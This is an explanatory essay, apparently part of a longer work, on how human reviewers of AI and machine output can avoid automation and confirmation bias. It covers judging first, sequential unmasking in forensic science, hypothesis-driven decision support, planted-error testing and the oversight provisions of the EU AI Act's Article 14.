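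Other experiments on having people judge before they see a machine's advice have also had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one in which judging first slightly improved predictions, one that found no difference, and one by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong advice. In a 2025 trial by Everett and colleagues, 70 clinicians diagnosed written cases. Those who saw a language model's opinion first scored 85%, those who gave their own opinion first scored 82%, and those with only conventional resources scored 75%. The difference between 85% and 82% was not statistically significant.

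Recording a first answer also lets an organisation see later when the AI changed someone's mind and whether the change was right. But for some work, producing a first answer takes far longer than it did with the X-rays. A programmer who had to write her own version of a program before reviewing the AI's would save no time by using the AI.

#### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

Forensic scientists have a broader version of this procedure. After the Madrid train bombings in 2004, FBI fingerprint examiners wrongly matched a print from the scene to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that, after seeing about ten similarities, the examiners began to "find" further details in the blurred print that they had taken from Mayfield's, and counted them towards the match.

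In 2008 Dan Krane and colleagues proposed *sequential unmasking* to prevent expectation-driven misreading in DNA analysis. An analyst interprets the sample from the crime scene and records the result before seeing any suspect's profile. A colleague holds back information that could bias the analyst and releases it in stages, only when the analyst needs it. Anything that could not help with the analysis, such as a confession, stays hidden. The analyst may revise the first interpretation later, but must record the change.

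An experiment by Bradford Ulery and colleagues (2015) shows why the record is useful. They asked 170 fingerprint examiners to mark the details they saw in a print, then compare it with a clear print and revise their marks if necessary. Examiners added or removed details in 90% of the cases where they declared a match. The one false match came from an examiner who had added almost all the matching details after seeing the clear print.

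But a revision can be correct. Examiners added details more often when the two prints came from the same finger, probably because the clear print helped them notice what was there. A rule against all revisions might have prevented the one false match, but would also have prevented some true ones. Recording the changes lets a second examiner look closely at a match that depends on late additions.

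The same method could help someone who checks an AI's reading of a smudged invoice. She would write down the total she sees on the invoice before looking at the AI's figure. If she changes a 1 to a 7 after seeing that figure, a colleague could check the digit. The method can't help if she and the AI misread the digit in the same way, because their figures would agree.

### Advice without a recommendation

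An AI can also help people weigh the evidence without recommending a conclusion. Computer scientist Tim Miller calls this *hypothesis-driven* support. A conventional system might report that two files match and explain why, while a hypothesis-driven one would let an investigator explore the evidence for and against a match. Recchia and colleagues did something similar when they gave their reviewers arguments for both answers.

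Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared the two approaches in an online experiment with 290 people in the UK. Participants saw sets of 16 words, some chosen to mislead, and decided whether a particular theme was present. One group had no help. The others had one of four forms of help from GPT-4, which was right 70% of the time. Everyone did ten practice puzzles with feedback, then ten more without it.

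Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity (*d′*) differed significantly between the groups, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence before saying that a theme was present. The table shows how far each form of help shifted the criterion (*c*) relative to no help.

| Form of help | Change in criterion | Clearly different from no help? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 | Yes |
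| Recommendation with an explanation | −0.34 | Yes |
| Recommendation with alternatives to explore | −0.21 | Yes |
| Evidence to explore, no recommendation | −0.09 | No |

Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias" because a test that measured only accuracy would miss it. They also found that people who knew more about the task had better sensitivity but were no better protected against the shift. The participants were members of the public, so the result may not apply to professionals.

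The case for removing recommendations is weaker than it looks in the table. Each change has a standard error of 0.06, so the gap of 0.10 between the first and last rows could easily be due to chance. The evidence that explanations lower the criterion is stronger, because the gap there is 0.25.

It is also unclear whether the shift was harmful. The baseline criterion was 1.16, so people were very reluctant to say a theme was present. If someone had a sensitivity of 1 and half of the puzzles contained the theme, at that criterion she would find 25% of the themes and wrongly report a theme in 5% of the puzzles without one. At 0.97, the criterion with a recommendation, she would find 32% and wrongly report a theme in 7%, making slightly fewer mistakes overall. The shift would be dangerous if saying yes meant accusing someone of a crime, but it might be welcome if it meant ordering a harmless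 test.

People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took an average of 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who had only a recommendation. Over 1,000 decisions, that is more than five extra hours. But their sensitivity improved the most between practice and test, so the extra effort might be worthwhile over more than 20 puzzles.

### Considering the opposite

Telling people to be objective seems to do little. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the experiment in which students judged studies of the death penalty. Asking students to be fair and unbiased had no noticeable effect. They told another group to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study's method the same way if it had produced the opposite result. These students showed much less bias in favour of their own side.

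The technique can also reduce anchoring. In an experiment that Thomas Mussweiler and colleagues published in 2000, 60 German car experts valued a used car after hearing a high or a low figure. Those who heard the high figure valued the car about 1,000 marks higher on average than those who heard the low one. When the experimenter asked what might be wrong with the figure, the gap fell to about 350 marks.

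In 2002 Lawrence Sanna and colleagues found that asking people for ten ways an event could have turned out differently made hindsight bias worse, while asking for two did not. People who struggle to think of a tenth alternative may conclude that there are no good ones. A reviewer should therefore probably look for one or two ways an AI's answer could be wrong, rather than fill in a long form.

Intelligence analysts sometimes use a matrix that lists every hypothesis against every piece of evidence, so that they don't consider only their favourite. Cheikes and colleagues tested the matrix in their experiment on the USS Iowa explosion, and it reduced confirmation bias only among people who had never worked as analysts. The experiment had 24 participants divided into four groups, so it is weak evidence about either novices or professionals.

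### Training for tactical decisions and stress

TADMUS researchers Marvin Cohen and colleagues turned a similar idea into training for naval officers. They taught officers to build a story that explained an aircraft's behaviour, look for evidence that conflicted with it, and examine the assumptions needed to explain that evidence away. An instructor might say that an infallible crystal ball had shown the officer's assessment to be wrong, and ask how that could be. Officers also learned to judge whether they had time to keep questioning.

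Cohen and colleagues reported that trained officers noticed more conflicting evidence and thought of more alternative explanations. This shows that the officers had learned the method, but it is weaker evidence that they would make better decisions in combat, because an officer can think of several explanations for a radar track and still choose the wrong one.

The training time is modest for a warship's crew but would be substantial for office staff. Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, put all of the programme's training at about 12½ hours. They selected 5½ hours of it for a final experiment, including 2½ hours on decision-making. For a team of six, the 5½ hours come to 33 working hours.

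In that experiment, eight teams with the training and the new displays would face the same Persian Gulf scenarios as eight teams with neither. This comparison can show whether the training and displays help when combined, but not which of them is responsible. Five other teams had used the displays without the training in a pilot. Johnston and colleagues also describe trouble getting observers to agree on how well a team had performed, which makes any effect harder to detect.

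#### Practice under stress

In *stress exposure training*, people first learn how stress is likely to affect them, then practise skills for coping with it, and finally do their tasks under increasing pressure. Teri Saunders and colleagues combined 37 studies of a closely related method in 1996. Training in that method had a correlation of about 0.30 with better performance and 0.51 with lower performance anxiety.

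In a 2001 experiment by James Driskell and colleagues, the benefits of stress training carried over to a kind of stress and a task that people had not practised. This matters because no exercise can reproduce combat. But these studies measured anxiety and general performance, so they are good evidence that trained people will make fewer mistakes, and much weaker evidence that their remaining mistakes will be less likely to favour what they already believed.

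General Crist wanted the Navy to measure human performance in battle simulations that pushed crews to their limits. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Carlucci also announced psychological testing for Aegis operators. Testing could help if some people are much more prone to expectation-driven misreading than others, but the inquiry had no evidence of that because it had studied only one crew on one morning.

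Fogarty's most direct proposal on expectation was to have some of the target drones in live missile practice simulate airliners. They would follow the routes and send the codes of commercial flights while flying close to simulated enemies. A crew that meets only attackers in training learns that firing is always right. Simulated airliners would let crews practice holding fire, though too many could teach them to hesitate when a real attacker approached.

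### Planting errors to see who catches them

An organisation can test whether its reviewers still notice mistakes by planting some. Airports do this with *threat image projection*, software that adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and alerts the screener immediately if she misses it. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands used the same principle.

Planted errors may also change how people search. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In later experiments, the researchers added short bursts of images in which targets were common and gave feedback on them. People then missed fewer targets in the ordinary images that followed. The bursts seem to have worked by making people more willing to report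 a target, which also led to more false alarms.

Measuring a reviewer's catch rate accurately takes many planted errors. If she catches 6 out of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be from 12% to 54%. If she catches 60 out of 200, the range narrows to between 24% and 37%. At one planted error per 100 outputs, she would have to review 20,000 outputs to reach that precision, so most organisations could measure a team more easily than an individual.

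Planted errors also have to resemble the AI's real ones. A reviewer who easily spots a planted spelling mistake may still miss an invented legal case. Someone must keep track of every planted error and remove it before it does harm. Reviewers who know about the practice may spend their effort guessing which errors are tests.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include some of those used in education, asylum cases and criminal proceedings. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply such systems in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware" of this tendency, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it.

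These rules do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. The Act therefore explicitly covers the expectation that the machine is reliable, but not a reviewer's own expectation about the answer. For example, the wording on automation bias does not cover a doctor who dismisses a correct AI warning because she is already sure that the patient is well, since she is relying on the AI too little.

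Other parts of Article 14 might still apply to her. A regulator could argue that she has not interpreted the output correctly, or that oversight which confirms people's prior opinions is not "effective", as the article requires. This reading is plausible, but the text is ambiguous. False confirmation is even harder to classify, because a doctor who agrees with a wrong AI may have relied on it or made the same mistake independently.

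The evidence that awareness helps is mixed. In a 2000 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues taught students about automation bias. The students followed fewer wrong instructions but missed as many events that the aid failed to announce. Faulty AI advice also misled the doctors in Pakistan despite their training. A provider that only added a warning to its manual would probably achieve little. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act should require measures that work.

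Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that Article 14 places the duty on the right people. It addresses the provider, who controls the software, but the employer decides how many cases reviewers must handle and how much training they get. A separate article requires employers to assign competent, trained people to oversight, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that courts would read the two articles together.

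Enforcement would be difficult because one wrong decision can't prove that someone was biased. An expert might have to look for patterns, such as approvals that came too quickly for anyone to have read the case. Setting a clear standard for when overseers recognise automation bias is an unsolved problem, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025).

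Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The article does not specify whether the second person may know what the first concluded. If they do, or if both start from the AI's match, their errors will be correlated and the second check will catch fewer mistakes than an independent one would.

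### Less wrong agreement, at what cost?

Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against automation bias could make people discount good advice. A measure must have this effect if it makes reviewers accept fewer wrong outputs without making them better at telling wrong outputs from right ones.

The condition for worthwhile review also applies to this trade-off. When there are only two possible answers, a remedy reduces total mistakes only if the drop in the rate at which people accept wrong outputs, divided by the drop in the rate at which they accept right ones, is greater than the ratio of right to wrong outputs.

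In the veterinary experiment, judging first made radiologists less likely to agree with the AI, by 4 percentage points when it was wrong and 2 points when it was right. Judging first would therefore reduce mistakes only if the AI were wrong on more than a third of findings, and it was wrong on about 6%. At that rate, judging first would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong output did at least about eight times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The estimates are imprecise, but the radiologists' overall accuracy was also no better when they judged first.

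Warnings, planted errors and the removal of recommendations may likewise reduce correct agreement with the AI along with wrong agreement, unless they also lead people to examine the evidence more closely. The improvement among Benk and Miller's participants who explored the evidence is a small sign that they might. But a fall in wrong agreement is not enough to show this, so tests of these remedies should also report how people respond when the AI is right.

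Giving people missing information can achieve a better trade-off between unsafe approvals and needless refusals. The best of the fuller prompts that Hossain and colleagues tested lowered approval of unsafe requests by 31 percentage points and approval of safe ones by about 6. This would reduce total mistakes if more than about 16% of requests were unsafe. If unsafe approvals did more harm than needless refusals, it would reduce total harm at a lower percentage.

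The moving range gate that Fogarty proposed has the least obvious trade-off of the remedies. It would have kept the crew from attributing a code from the airfield to the airliner, while still letting them receive the codes of any F-14 they selected.
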